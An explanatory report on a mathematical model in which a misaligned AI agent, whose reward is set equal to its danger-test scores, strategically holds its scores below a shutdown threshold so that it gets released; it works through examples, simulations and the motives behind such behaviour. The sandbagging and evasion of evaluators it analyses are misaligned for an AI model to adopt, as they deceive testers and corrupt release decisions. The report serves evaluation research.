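# Setting an AI agent's reward equal to its danger-test scores: what the assumption means and where it fails

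## What does it mean to set an agent's reward equal to its danger scores?

A dangerous-capability test measures how well an AI system can do something harmful, such as breaking into a computer network or helping someone build a weapon. Developers and government institutes usually run these tests on a new AI model before its release, and the results influence whether the public gets the model and with what restrictions. Some researchers study the tests mathematically, treating the system under test as a rational agent, so they have to specify the agent's goal. One simple choice, which this report calls reward-identification, is to assume that the agent tries to maximize its test score, the same number that testers use as a measure of danger.

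### The tests and the decisions that hang on them

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) lists nine dangerous capabilities for developers to look for, including cyber-offence, deception, weapons acquisition and a model's ability to break out of its environment and spread. A test for one of these capabilities is a set of tasks with a score.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a test of this kind on Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic announced in April 2026. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model first faced capture-the-flag challenges, in which it had to exploit a weakness in a computer system to retrieve a hidden "flag". It succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level challenges, which no model had completed before April 2025. AISI also built a simulated 32-step attack on a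 corporate network, from reconnaissance to full takeover, which it estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview finished the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that a month later a newer version finished it in 6 of 10 attempts.

A computer can check whether a model has found a flag, but other tests need people. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which deals with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, describes studies in which non-experts draft attack plans with or without a model's help and specialists grade the plans. The grader is the program, person or other AI model that gives the result a number. That number is the danger score, and a higher score means the tested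 model is more dangerous.

Shevlane and colleagues expected three kinds of tester: the developer, outside researchers given access by the developer, and independent auditors. Outsiders now do a growing share of the testing, but they often have little time, limited access to the model and limited information about it, as Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*.

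The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that companies and governments base highly consequential release decisions partly on such tests. They usually do this by setting thresholds. Some developers withhold a model or stop developing it if it crosses a threshold; others, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), set a series of thresholds and apply stronger safeguards at each one. Anthropic takes the second approach. In September 2026, it judged that its newest model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to make a novel one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes the two resulting versions, one for general use that blocks certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity, and a more permissive one for vetted users only. The company kept this arrangement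 for the successor model in November, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

### Can do, tends to do, and holds back

AISI explicitly directed Mythos Preview to attack the simulated network. In a later cyber test, AISI also switched off the filters that normally block dangerous behaviour, to see what the models could do without them. Both choices make sense for measuring skill, but they don't show whether a model would attack anything without being told to.

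*A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) describes capability as what a system can do and propensity as what it tends to do. A system can easily have a capability without a strong tendency to use it. In *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) give the example of a system with excellent communication skills and little tendency to manipulate people. It will probably do badly at persuasion tasks because of that low tendency rather than a lack of skill.

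Capability and propensity also need different mathematical models. A standard model from the theory of human testing gives the chance of success on a task as $\sigma(a(\theta - b))$, where $\theta$ is the test-taker's ability, $b$ is the task's difficulty, $a$ sets how sharply success depends on the gap between them, and $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. In this model, more ability never lowers the chance of success. With a propensity, too much can be as bad as too little. For example, a reckless investor takes bad bets and a timid one turns down good bets. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues therefore multiply a rising curve by a falling one, so that the chance of success is highest in an ideal range and drops on either side. When they tried this on six families of language models, capability and propensity together predicted success better than either did alone.

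A danger score is an imperfect measure of capability. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) distinguishes competence (having an ability) from performance (successfully showing it). Testers see only performance, so a model may score low because it lacks the skill, because the testers prompted it badly, or because it held back on purpose.

Sandbagging means holding back on purpose. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) describes it as a tendency of models to strategically under-represent their abilities where this may be in their interests. Predicting when a system will sandbag therefore requires knowing what its interests are, and a capability test doesn't measure those.

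### The assumption

In September 2025, Dyer, Jarne Ornia and colleagues at the University of Oxford supplied them by assumption. Their paper, *Sandbagging in a Simple Survival Bandit Problem*, describes an agent that goes through a series of test tasks. In each round it picks an action, the action leads with some probability to one of several outcomes, and the outcome earns a danger score. The testers keep a running total. If the total reaches a safety threshold, written $h^*$, they shut the agent down or retrain it. If the agent gets through all $T$ test rounds below the threshold, they release it, and it then acts without supervision for another $T'$ rounds. This is a tripwire in its simplest form. Real developers have no settled way to combine separate danger results into one verdict, as *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* points out.

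In decision theory, a reward function is a rule that gives each outcome a number, and the modelled agent tries to maximize the expected total of those numbers. The function describes the preferences of a finished agent, so it is different from the feedback, also called reward, that developers give a model during training. A policy is a rule for which action to take in each situation, which in this model consists of the round and the running total so far.

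Suppose testers give a model ten hacking tasks. They award 0 points for a result with nothing dangerous in it, 5 for getting partway into the target system and 10 for a full break-in, and they will withhold the model if its total reaches 60. One policy is to break in fully on the first five tasks, then fail the rest on purpose. A model that follows this policy earns 50 points, and the testers release it. If it could have broken into all ten systems, it is sandbagging.

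Whether an agent would choose that policy depends on its reward function. Dyer and colleagues call their agent misaligned, meaning that it is motivated, "for one reason or another", to take dangerous actions. (The word is often used more broadly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* applies it to any propensity to behave in ways that conflict with the intentions of developers, users or society, which would include a chatbot that flatters its users against its developer's wishes.) Dyer and colleagues give two possible reasons for the motive. The agent might have its own incentives to take actions that endanger humans, or training might have made it helpful to whoever prompts it, even when the help threatens others. In either case, they capture the motive by "identifying the agent's reward function R with the test scores".

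"Identifying" here has its mathematical meaning of setting two things equal, as when one identifies the points of a line with the real numbers. The modeller assumes that the agent's reward equals its danger scores, and nobody in the model infers what the agent wants from those scores.

Setting an agent's reward equal to its danger scores turns a measurement of what it can do into a statement about what it wants. Shevlane and colleagues set a partial precedent when they proposed treating a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would suffice for extreme harm, *assuming* misuse or misalignment. But their rule of thumb is only a guide to how cautious a developer should be. It leaves open what a misaligned model would pursue, whereas equating reward with the scores specifies that goal exactly.

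### Four claims in one equation

Write $s(y)$ for the danger score of an outcome $y$, and $R(y)$ for what that outcome is worth to the agent. The assumption is

$$R(y) = s(y) \quad \text{for every outcome } y.$$

It looks like a single statement, but an agent could satisfy part of it and not the rest.

The agent ranks outcomes as the test does. In the hacking example, it prefers a full break-in to a partial one, and a partial one to a harmless failure. It has no preference between outcomes with the same score, so if a break-in that took a brilliant new exploit and one that took a guessed password both earned 10 points, the agent values them equally.

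The agent also values outcomes on the test's scale, which is a stronger condition than ranking them in the same order. Ignoring the threshold, suppose the agent can choose between a certain partial break-in, worth 5 points, and a gamble with even chances of 10 and 0. The gamble is also worth 5 points on average, so an agent whose reward is the score has no preference. An agent with the same ranking that values a partial break-in at only 2 would take the gamble. Dyer and colleagues start from a preference relation that some nonnegative function represents. Many such functions fit the same ranking, and setting $R$ equal to the scores picks out one of them.

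Setting the reward equal to the danger score also fixes which outcomes are worth zero to the agent. Dyer and colleagues take a score of 0 to mean that the test detected no danger in the response. A released agent that spends a round on useful, harmless work therefore gains nothing from that round, just as it would gain nothing if it had been shut down. Adding one point to the reward for every outcome would leave the ranking of outcomes and the gaps between them unchanged. But the agent would then gain something from every round in which it was still running, which would give it an extra reason to avoid shutdown. The position of the zero therefore matters a good deal, although the test's designers presumably chose it without considering how much a harmless result should be worth to the agent.

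The modelled agent also values outcomes in the same way during the test and after release. No grader is present after release, but the agent still collects reward from the same function. Breaking into a practice server that the testers set up and breaking into a hospital's server are equally attractive to it, provided that the grader would have given each 10 points. Release is worth waiting for because the $T'$ unsupervised rounds offer the same rewards as the test, with no threshold.

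Last, the agent values nothing but its scores. The reward function has no term for honesty, effort, the user's approval or the developer's instructions. Survival matters only because, in the model, a shutdown cancels the points the agent has collected and prevents it from collecting more. An agent that wanted high scores but also slightly disliked deceiving its testers would not fit the assumption.

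### Why a modeller would want this

In return, the modeller gets a simpler model, in which one number is the agent's motive, the trigger for shutdown and the testers' evidence. In the hacking example, a full break-in gives the agent ten more points of reward but also moves it ten points closer to shutdown, when it would lose everything. This is enough to create a conflict between acting now and waiting for release. Dyer and colleagues use that conflict to show that a rational agent will, under certain conditions, hold its scores down.

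The assumption also comes partly from earlier work on bandit problems, named after the one-armed bandits of casinos, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among actions with uncertain payoffs. In 2022, Riou, Honda and Sugiyama studied a "survival" version, in which play stops if the accumulated reward falls below a set level. Using one number for both the reward and the stopping rule is natural there, because a gambler wants money and also needs it to keep playing. Dyer and colleagues reversed the limit, so that play stops when the total gets too high, but kept the single number.

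Separating the agent's rewards from its danger scores would complicate the model. It would need a second function, an account of how the two are related, and a second running total, since the testers would be adding up scores while the shutdown penalty cancelled rewards. The testers would also see only the scores. When the two are equal, the scores also record what the agent gained in each round it survived. Dyer and colleagues rely on that record alone, without access to the AI model's inner workings, when they build a statistical test to tell a sandbagging agent from an incompetent one.

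## What does such an agent do when too high a total gets it shut down?

An agent that earns exactly what the test measures has an incentive to act dangerously in every round. But if it does, its running total soon reaches the safety threshold, and the testers shut it down before it can collect more. Dyer and colleagues worked out the best policy for an agent that knows these rules. Roughly, the agent takes the points it can while staying below the threshold and plays safe for the rest of the test. Their model reverses an older problem about gamblers, which is easier to understand first.

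### Gamblers who can go broke

An agent in an ordinary bandit problem has a fixed number of pulls and must use some of them to learn how well each slot machine, or "arm", pays. A bad start does little harm, because the agent can keep playing and make up the loss.

Perotto, Bourgais and colleagues (2019), in *Open Problem*, asked what happens if the agent starts with a limited budget and a run of losses can ruin it. Riou, Honda and Sugiyama (2022), in *The Survival Bandit Problem*, gave the first answers. Their agent starts with a budget $B$, and each round adds a reward between −1 and 1. Play stops as soon as the budget runs out, which means the rewards total $-B$ or less. One of their examples is a trial of two medicines in which each round is a patient, and an ethics committee decides beforehand how badly the patients may do before the trial has to stop. Another is an investor who has to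 quit when the money runs out.

For ordinary bandits, some policies do nearly as well as possible whatever the arms turn out to be. Riou and colleagues proved that no such policy exists once the agent can go broke. Whatever policy it follows, another would earn far more on some sets of arms.

The arm that keeps the agent alive may also differ from the arm with the highest average reward. Suppose one arm wins 1 point 10% of the time, loses 1 point 1% of the time and otherwise does nothing. A second arm wins 1 point 60% of the time and loses 1 point 30% of the time. The second arm earns more on average, 0.3 points per pull against 0.09. But an agent that starts with 2 points and pulls only the second arm has a 25% chance of eventually running out of points, against 1% if it pulls only the first. Riou and colleagues conclude that a good policy should focus first on survival, and on reward once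 the risk of ruin has faded.

*Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues, May 2025), by several members of the Oxford group behind the sandbagging paper, studies how this affects an agent's preferences. It assumes that the agent already knows the odds of every action and wants the highest expected total. An agent with a large budget picks the action with the best average. With a small budget and many rounds to go, it picks the safest action, because ruin would make it miss all the later rounds. With a small budget and few rounds to go, it may gamble recklessly, since it can't lose more than it has, which economists call limited liability.

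Their coin game shows the last two cases. A player has \$1 and chooses each round between a silver coin, which always pays \$1, and a gold coin, which wins or loses \$10 with equal probability. The gold coin pays nothing on average. Yet in a game of three rounds, a player who starts with gold and then plays as well as possible ends up with \$6.88 on average, against \$6.50 for one who starts with silver. Gold is the better start because a player who loses the first round loses only the \$1 it has, not the full \$10. In a game of ten rounds, silver is the better start because bankruptcy would forfeit nine more rounds of safe income.

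Jarne Ornia and colleagues gave both games to three reasoning models, OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. All three chose gold in the short game and silver in the long one. When the researchers told them to answer the short game quickly without thinking, all three switched to silver. The researchers acknowledge that a handful of prompts proves little, but the results show that models of early 2025 could work out this sort of calculation when they were allowed to reason.

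### Turning the limit over

When Dyer and colleagues changed the shutdown limit from a minimum total to a maximum, they also ruled out negative scores, so the running total can never fall.

The more reward an agent has earned from its danger tests, the closer it is to being shut down. A gambler's wins, by contrast, provide both income and protection against ruin. The agent also can't lower its total, because the lowest it can score in any round is 0.

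The agent under test differs from a gambler in the survival bandit problem in two other ways. It doesn't have to learn anything, because it knows from the start how likely each action is to produce each outcome. It also moves on to a release period with no limit, whereas the gambler stops after the last round.

### The rules, step by step

The model has finitely many actions and outcomes. Action $a$ leads to outcome $y$ with probability $p_a(y)$, and $R(y)$ is both the danger score and the reward.

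Write $h_t$ for the running total after test round $t$, starting from $h_0 = 0$. If that round's outcome is $Y_t$, then

$$h_t = \min\{h^*,\; h_{t-1} + R(Y_t)\}.$$

If the total reaches $h^*$, it stays there and the run is over. The paper's prose uses "exceeds", but its equations end the run when the total equals the threshold, so with a threshold of 200, a total of exactly 200 is a fail. The total does not change during the $T'$ rounds of release.

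The agent doesn't simply collect $R(Y_t)$ each time. During the test it collects a modified reward:

$$\tilde R_t = \begin{cases} R(Y_t) & \text{if } h_{t-1} + R(Y_t) < h^*, \\ -h_{t-1} & \text{if } h_{t-1} + R(Y_t) \ge h^*. \end{cases}$$

After a shutdown it collects 0 in every round, and after a release it collects $R(Y_t)$ as usual.

The second line takes away everything the agent has earned so far. Suppose the threshold is 200 and the agent scores 90, 70, 0 and 90. Its total goes to 90, then 160, stays at 160, and would go to 250 in the fourth round. Its modified rewards are 90, 70, 0 and −160, which add up to zero. This happens in every run that ends in a shutdown, however much the agent had earned. Adding up the rounds therefore turns the agent's problem into something quite short. It wants a policy that maximizes the expected value of

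$$\begin{cases} h_T + (\text{earnings after release}) & \text{if } h_T < h^*, \\ 0 & \text{if the testers shut it down.} \end{cases}$$

How far the agent overshoots the threshold makes no difference. If its total is 190 and the threshold is 200, it loses exactly as much by scoring 10 as by scoring 90, because either score gets it shut down.

The rule that shutdown wipes out everything the agent has earned fits a gambler, who has no money left after going broke. It fits less well for an agent that wants to break into computers, because shutting it down after two break-ins prevents a third but doesn't undo the first two. The rule gives the agent more reason to be cautious, since it has past earnings to protect as well as future ones.

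Dyer and colleagues suggest that a capable AI system might reason in these terms if it knew how the test worked and had "some form of intrinsic survival drive". The equations contain no such drive, so it would be an additional motive.

### One round, worked by hand

The main trade-off appears even in the smallest version of the model. Suppose there is one test round and the threshold is 10. The agent has two actions. The dangerous one scores 5 with probability 0.7 and 10 with probability 0.3, for an average of 6.5. The safe one always scores 1. After release the agent has no reason to hold back, so it takes the dangerous action every time and earns an average of 6.5 per round.

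If the agent plays safe in the test, it earns 1 point and always gets released. Its expected reward is

$$1 + 6.5\,T'.$$

If it plays dangerously, there is a 30% chance that it scores 10, reaches the threshold and ends up with nothing. Otherwise it keeps its 5 points and gets released, so its expected reward is

$$0.7 \times (5 + 6.5\,T') = 3.5 + 4.55\,T'.$$

By playing safe, the agent gives up 2.5 points now but avoids a 30% risk of losing the release. Avoiding that risk is worth $0.3 \times 6.5 = 1.95$ points per released round, so the two policies are equally good when $1.95\,T' = 2.5$, or $T' \approx 1.28$. If the release period is longer than that, the agent sandbags.

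| Released rounds ($T'$) | Safe action | Dangerous action | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3.5 | dangerous |
| 1 | 7.5 | 8.05 | dangerous |
| 2 | 14 | 12.6 | safe |
| 10 | 66 | 49 | safe |

Rounds come in whole numbers, so two are enough. A deployed AI system might handle millions of requests after a test of a few hundred tasks. If anything like this calculation applied to it, what it could gain after release would easily outweigh what it could gain during the test.

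### What survival is worth

With more than one test round, the agent has to consider how its score in one round will affect its choices in later rounds. It only needs to track the current total and the number of rounds left, because nothing else about the past affects what comes next. It can therefore find the best policy by working backwards. It first finds the best action in the last round for every possible total, then uses the values of those actions to find the best action in the round before, and so on back to the first round.

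The first of two propositions in Dyer and colleagues describes the values that come out of this procedure. Let $v_t(h)$ be the expected reward from round $t$ onwards for an agent that has total $h$ and plays as well as possible. Let $a_1$ be the action with the highest mean score and $\mu_1$ that mean. Then

$$v_t(h) = \nu_t(h) + P_{\text{surv}}(h) \cdot T' \mu_1,$$

where $\nu_t(h)$ is the expected modified reward over the rest of the test and $P_{\text{surv}}(h)$ is the probability of getting through it below the threshold. In the one-round example, the dangerous action has $\nu = 3.5$ and a survival probability of 0.7, while the safe action has $\nu = 1$ and a survival probability of 1.

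The proof works backwards from the end of the last test round. At that point, an agent below the threshold has an expected future reward of $T'\mu_1$, because it will take its favourite action $T'$ times, and an agent at the threshold has an expected future reward of zero. Each step backwards averages over the possible outcomes of one more round, which keeps the two terms separate.

This proposition is mostly bookkeeping, but it shows where the length of the release period enters. $T'$ appears only in the term for survival. The agent's earnings in the test, on the other hand, can never be worth as much as $h^*$, because an agent that reaches $h^*$ loses them. As the release period gets longer, survival therefore counts for more and more, and the points at stake in the test for relatively less. One can put a number on this. If $P_{\max}$ is the best chance of survival that any policy offers,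 the survival chance of the optimal agent is at least

$$P_{\max} \cdot \frac{T'\mu_1}{T'\mu_1 + h^*}.$$

If the agent accepted a lower chance of survival than this, points from the test could not make up for the loss. For example, when the release is worth 39 times the threshold, the agent gives up at most 2.5% of its best possible chance of survival.

### When the safest action wins

The second proposition gives a condition under which the agent will choose the action most likely to avoid shutdown, whatever that action scores. It is based on comparing the safest action with a higher-scoring one, for an agent whose total is $h$.

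Suppose that switching to the tempting action lowers the chance of surviving the test by at least $\beta$. Suppose also that it raises the agent's expected test earnings, counting only the runs in which it survives, by at most $\varepsilon$. Each run that ends in shutdown costs the agent the $h$ points it already has and the $T'\mu_1$ points it would have earned after release. Switching is therefore a mistake whenever $\beta\,(h + T'\mu_1) \ge \varepsilon$, which is the same as

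$$h \ge \frac{\varepsilon}{\beta} - T'\mu_1.$$

The condition matches the one-round example exactly. The dangerous action lowers the survival probability by $\beta = 0.3$ and raises the earnings from surviving runs by $\varepsilon = 3.5 - 1 = 2.5$. The agent starts with $h = 0$, so the condition becomes $0 \ge 8.33 - 6.5\,T'$, which again gives $T' \ge 1.28$. In longer games the condition is sufficient but not necessary. An agent that doesn't meet it may still prefer the safest action, or may hold back partly by choosing a moderately dangerous one.

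Using the condition requires values of $\beta$ and $\varepsilon$ that hold for a whole range of totals. The paper's Assumption 1 supplies them by assuming that there is some level $\hat h$ below the threshold such that, for every total from $\hat h$ up to $h^*$, a single action offers the best chance of survival, it beats every other action by at least $\beta$, and the differences in earnings are at most $\varepsilon$.

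Dyer and colleagues show that this always holds for some $\hat h$ if the lowest possible score is 0 and one action is more likely than any other to score exactly 0. These requirements are mild, but the $\hat h$ they guarantee is very close to the threshold, below it by only the smallest positive score. If an agent's total is between $\hat h$ and the threshold, any score above zero gets it shut down.

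If the threshold is 200, the smallest positive score is 10 and the agent has 190 points, any positive score would get it shut down, so it has to score 0 in every remaining round. Even with no prospect of release ($T' = 0$), it would choose the safest action, because it would otherwise lose its 190 points. The guaranteed result is therefore partly a consequence of the rule that shutdown wipes out points already scored.

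The proposition applies only to totals of at least $\hat h$, because its proof uses the bounds $\beta$ and $\varepsilon$, which Assumption 1 supplies only for those totals. As printed, it states that the agent prefers the safest action for every total between $\varepsilon/\beta - T'\mu_1$ and $h^*$. When the release period is long, the lower end of that interval is a large negative number, so the interval seems to include every possible total and the agent would play safe from the first round. The simulation in the same paper confirms that this reading is wrong, because with a generous threshold the agent opens with several rounds of its most dangerous action.

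Dyer and colleagues count an agent as sandbagging if, at any point in the test, the rules lead it to take an action with a lower mean score than its best one. One such round out of fifty is enough. The theory guarantees at least one for an agent that reaches the edge of the shutdown limit. The evidence that an agent holds back from early on comes from the simulation.

### Fifty rounds on a computer

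The simulated test has $T = 50$ rounds, six possible outcomes and five actions. The outcomes range from "totally safe", which scores 0, to "extremely dangerous", which scores 90. The table gives the probability of each score under each action.

| Action | 0 | 10 | 20 | 50 | 70 | 90 | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a_1$ | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.75 | 78.4 |
| $a_2$ | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 54.9 |
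| $a_3$ | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 53 |
| $a_4$ | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 25 |
| $a_5$ | 0.95 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 2.4 |

This table gives the last probability for $a_3$ as 0.5, where the paper prints 0.05. The printed value is almost certainly a misprint, because it makes the row add up to 0.55, while 0.5 makes it add up to 1 and gives the stated mean of 53.

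Dyer and colleagues tested four settings. With a strict threshold of 200, they tried release periods of $2T$ (100 rounds) and $20T$ (1,000 rounds). With a more lenient threshold of 1,000, they tried $20T$ and $2000T$ (100,000 rounds).

The agent held back in all four cases. Under the strict threshold, it soon settled on $a_5$, the action that almost always scores 0. Under the lenient one, it played $a_1$ for roughly the first 5 to 10 rounds and then a mixture of weaker actions. Those first rounds bring in about 390 to 780 points on average, so the agent used up much of its allowance at the start. With the longer release period, it stopped playing $a_1$ somewhat earlier, then switched more often between $a_5$ and stronger actions such as $a_2$. With the shorter one, it stuck more closely to $a_5$. These finer differences come from example runs, so they deserve less weight than the basic pattern.

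The strict threshold, a limit of 200, allows at most two answers in the two most dangerous categories, not three as the paper says, because three answers scored 70 add up to 210. The paper makes the same mistake with the lenient threshold, which allows 14 answers scored 70 or 11 scored 90, while the paper's percentages imply 15 and 12. The simulated behaviour doesn't depend on these counts, since they only describe the thresholds in words.

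With these numbers, it is not very surprising that the agent holds back. An agent that played $a_1$ throughout would score 3,920 on average over the test. It would typically reach the strict threshold in its third round and the lenient one by about the thirteenth. Shutdown would leave it with nothing, so full danger in every round is hardly a serious option, even with no release period. The simulated test is long enough that the agent must hold back whatever the value of $T'$, which only affects how it does so, whereas in the one-round example the agent's choice depended on $T'$.

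The release is also worth far more than the test in all four settings. Even the shortest release period is worth $100 \times 78.4 = 7{,}840$ points, while the most an agent can leave the test with under the strict threshold is 190. By the bound given earlier, the optimal agent's chance of survival is then at least 97.5% of the best possible, so making the release ten times longer can't make the agent much more cautious.

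Even the safest policy, playing $a_5$ in all 50 rounds, reaches the strict threshold of 200 about 18% of the time, because a few unlucky high scores are enough. This threshold would therefore also stop nearly one in five agents that could do nothing more dangerous than $a_5$. The lenient threshold almost never stops such an agent, which is why a sandbagging agent has room for several rounds of $a_1$ under it.

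To pass, an agent must average fewer than 4 points per round under the strict threshold, or fewer than 20 under the lenient one. After release it averages 78.4. A tester who took the test scores at face value would therefore underestimate the danger by a factor of about 20 under the strict threshold and about 4 under the lenient one.

### The end of the test

The rules also imply that the agent can become more dangerous again near the end. In the last test round under the strict threshold, an agent with a total of 100 or less can't reach 200 even with a score of 90. It therefore runs no risk of shutdown and plays $a_1$, for a mean score of 78.4 in that round. At a total of 110, a score of 90 would end its run, and $a_1$ produces that score three times out of four. The agent therefore plays $a_5$ instead, and its mean score drops to 2.4.

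Riou and colleagues point out that a gambler who can lose at most 1 point per round can't go broke once the budget is larger than the number of rounds left, so the problem becomes an ordinary bandit problem. Similarly, the agent in the reversed model can choose any action without risking shutdown once even the highest score in every remaining round would leave its total below the threshold. Under the lenient threshold, this can happen with ten rounds left if the total is no more than 90.

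To behave like this, an agent has to know exactly when the test ends, as well as the threshold, the scores and the probability of each outcome. Dyer and colleagues suggest that testers keep the agent from knowing how strict the threshold is and how long it may act freely afterwards. In the model, an agent that overestimates $h^*$ takes more points than it safely can, and one that underestimates $T'$ is less willing to give up points in the test for the sake of the release. Both mistakes make it easier to notice that the agent is hiding some of its ability, which helps the statistical test for sandbagging that Dyer and colleagues build on the model.

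### Hiding without the equation

*Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) models strategic behaviour under test without tying the agent's reward to its scores. It treats the agent's preferences as unknown and studies what rules a developer should set in advance. As in the bandit model, the agent can pretend to be less capable than it is, but not more capable. They find that if more capable systems have preferences closer to the developer's, a well-designed evaluation can do as well as if the developer knew the system's capability and preferences. If more capable systems have preferences further from the developer's, asking systems to reveal this information achieves nothing, and the developer can only impose the same restrictions on all of them.

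*AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) describes a simpler game, closer to the bandit model. An evaluator tests an AI system and then decides whether to deploy it. In the paper's example, a misaligned system gets 0 if it isn't deployed and 1 if it takes its preferred action after deployment. It gets no reward for anything it does during the test, so a system that can recognise the test will behave well until it is over.

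So a modeller can predict hiding without reward-identification, as long as the agent wants something it can only get after release. Setting the reward equal to the danger score also gives the agent a reason to act dangerously during the test. Under a lenient threshold, the system in Kovařík and colleagues' game would show nothing dangerous, while Dyer and colleagues' agent would take the most dangerous action it can for the first several rounds and would still probably pass.

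## Which motives could the assumption stand for?

Whether a real AI system would hide its abilities in a test depends on its motives, which Dyer and colleagues leave open. Their equation covers both an agent with its own incentive for dangerous acts and one that helps out of trained habit. It also seems to fit an agent they don't discuss, one that wants the score itself. All three could do equally well on an ordinary hacking test, but they would behave differently when threatened with shutdown and after release.

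### Three agents behind one equation

In the hacking example, testers give 10 points for a full break-in and withhold the model if its total reaches 60. An agent with an intrinsic incentive wants the break-ins themselves. The equation fits such an agent only if it values practice break-ins as much as real ones. An agent that hacks to steal money or do damage wouldn't, because a practice server holds no money and nobody depends on it.

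An agent trained to complete whatever task it is given breaks into a system because a tester asked it to. It has no desire to cause harm and would write a sonnet just as readily if asked. Its reward matches the danger score during the test because the testers set only dangerous tasks, and completing one always earns danger points.

A score-seeker wants the grader to record a high number. It could get that number by breaking in, by finding the flag in a file that the testers forgot to delete, or by altering the record.

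In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting reward. This choice would distinguish a score-seeker from the other two agents. In a hacking test, the agent might choose between getting 10 points without breaking in and breaking in where no grader will see, for no points. The score-seeker would take the points, while an agent that wants break-ins, or wants to do what the tester asked, would break in.

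### Nine predictions

The table shows the predicted behavior for each motive in three situations. In the ordinary test, as far as the agent knows, its score doesn't affect its future. In the test with a threshold, the agent knows testers will shut it down if its total score gets too high. After release, the agent works for users and nobody scores what it does.

| Motive | Ordinary danger test | Test where a high score brings shutdown | After release, with no test |
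|---|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic incentive (wants the dangerous outcome) | Acts dangerously, if practice targets count for it | Holds back and waits for release | Acts dangerously whenever it can, unprompted |
| Trained-in incentive (completes whatever task someone sets) | Does the tasks as well as it can | Does the tasks anyway and gets shut down | Acts dangerously only when a user's request calls for it |
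| Score-seeking (wants the number) | Gets the highest score it can, by cheating if that works | Takes the points on offer, since release brings no more | Has no score to gain, so its behaviour is hard to predict |

The agents behave differently under the threat of shutdown, and only the agent with an intrinsic incentive behaves as Dyer and colleagues predict. Even then, the details depend on whether practice targets matter to it. If it cares only about real damage, it would play safe throughout the test, like the system in Kovařík and colleagues' game.

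The prediction for the helpful agent depends on which disposition training produced. If training made the agent do the task at hand with no regard for later tasks, it has no reason to stop at 50 points. It completes the sixth break-in, and the testers withhold the agent.

An agent that wants to complete as many tasks as possible over its lifetime will sandbag, because release will bring many more tasks. But the model wrongly predicts what it does after release. Suppose one user request in a hundred is for a break-in, which scores 10 danger points, and the agent always succeeds. It then averages 0.1 points per request. The model predicts 10, because in the model a released agent takes its most dangerous action every time. This agent values a completed harmless request as much as a completed break-in, although the harmless one has a danger score of zero. Its reward equalled the danger score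 only while testers were choosing the tasks.

### A pure score-seeker has nothing to wait for

An agent that wants actual scores gets no value from the rounds after release, because no grader scores them. The term for the value of release, $T'\mu_1$, is therefore zero.

In the one-round example, a score-seeker therefore picks the dangerous action however long the release period is, and never switches to the safe one.

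In a longer test, the rule that shutdown wipes out earlier points would still make a score-seeker careful, but that rule makes little sense for this motive because shutting an agent down doesn't erase marks a grader has already given. If the marks stand, an agent that always took the most dangerous action in the 50-round simulation with a threshold of 200 would cross the threshold with about 250 points on average. No policy could earn more than 280, which would require climbing carefully to 190 and then scoring 90. A patient score-seeker might therefore gain up to about 30 more points, but it would still end by crossing the threshold on purpose.

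The reward in the model must therefore stand for what the scores measure, such as the break-in, and not for the scores. The literal reading can still hold in one case. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, distinguishes agents that care about the output of a physical reward process from agents that care about what some hypothetical evaluator would think, which he calls a "platonic" reward process. An agent of the platonic kind could value a break-in at a hospital because the test would have given it 10 points. Its reward would equal the test score exactly, including where the grader made mistakes.

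Such an agent is also unlikely to exist. Carlsmith suspects that models are more likely to follow whichever reward process is in force than to stay attached to an old one, because continued training would penalise that attachment when the process changed. It would also be strange for a model to have learned to want danger scores, since developers mainly use them to decide whether to release the model, not to train it.

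Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, call a score-seeker's behavior after release ambiguous, but they suggest that it might act as if it could still be in training. Developers may also keep training an AI while people use it. Release would then offer further rewards, and a score-seeker could have a reason to sandbag after all. But it would be waiting for the rewards that developers give for useful work, so the danger after release would come from its attempts to please or cheat the new grader. The model's prediction of maximum danger in every round would still be wrong.

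### Does training on a reward make an agent want it?

Developers train AI models partly by reinforcement learning. The model acts, a grader gives the action a number called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make highly rewarded actions more likely. Turner argues that a model trained this way doesn't necessarily want reward.

Suppose a trainer presses a reward button whenever a robot puts trash in a bin. At those moments the robot is probably processing information about the trash, so training strengthens whatever led it to notice the trash and pick it up. Training doesn't strengthen a plan to get the button pressed, because the robot had no such plan. If the robot later learns how the button works, it can predict that pressing the button would train it to keep doing so instead of picking up trash, which gives it a reason to leave the button alone if it cares about clearing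 up trash.

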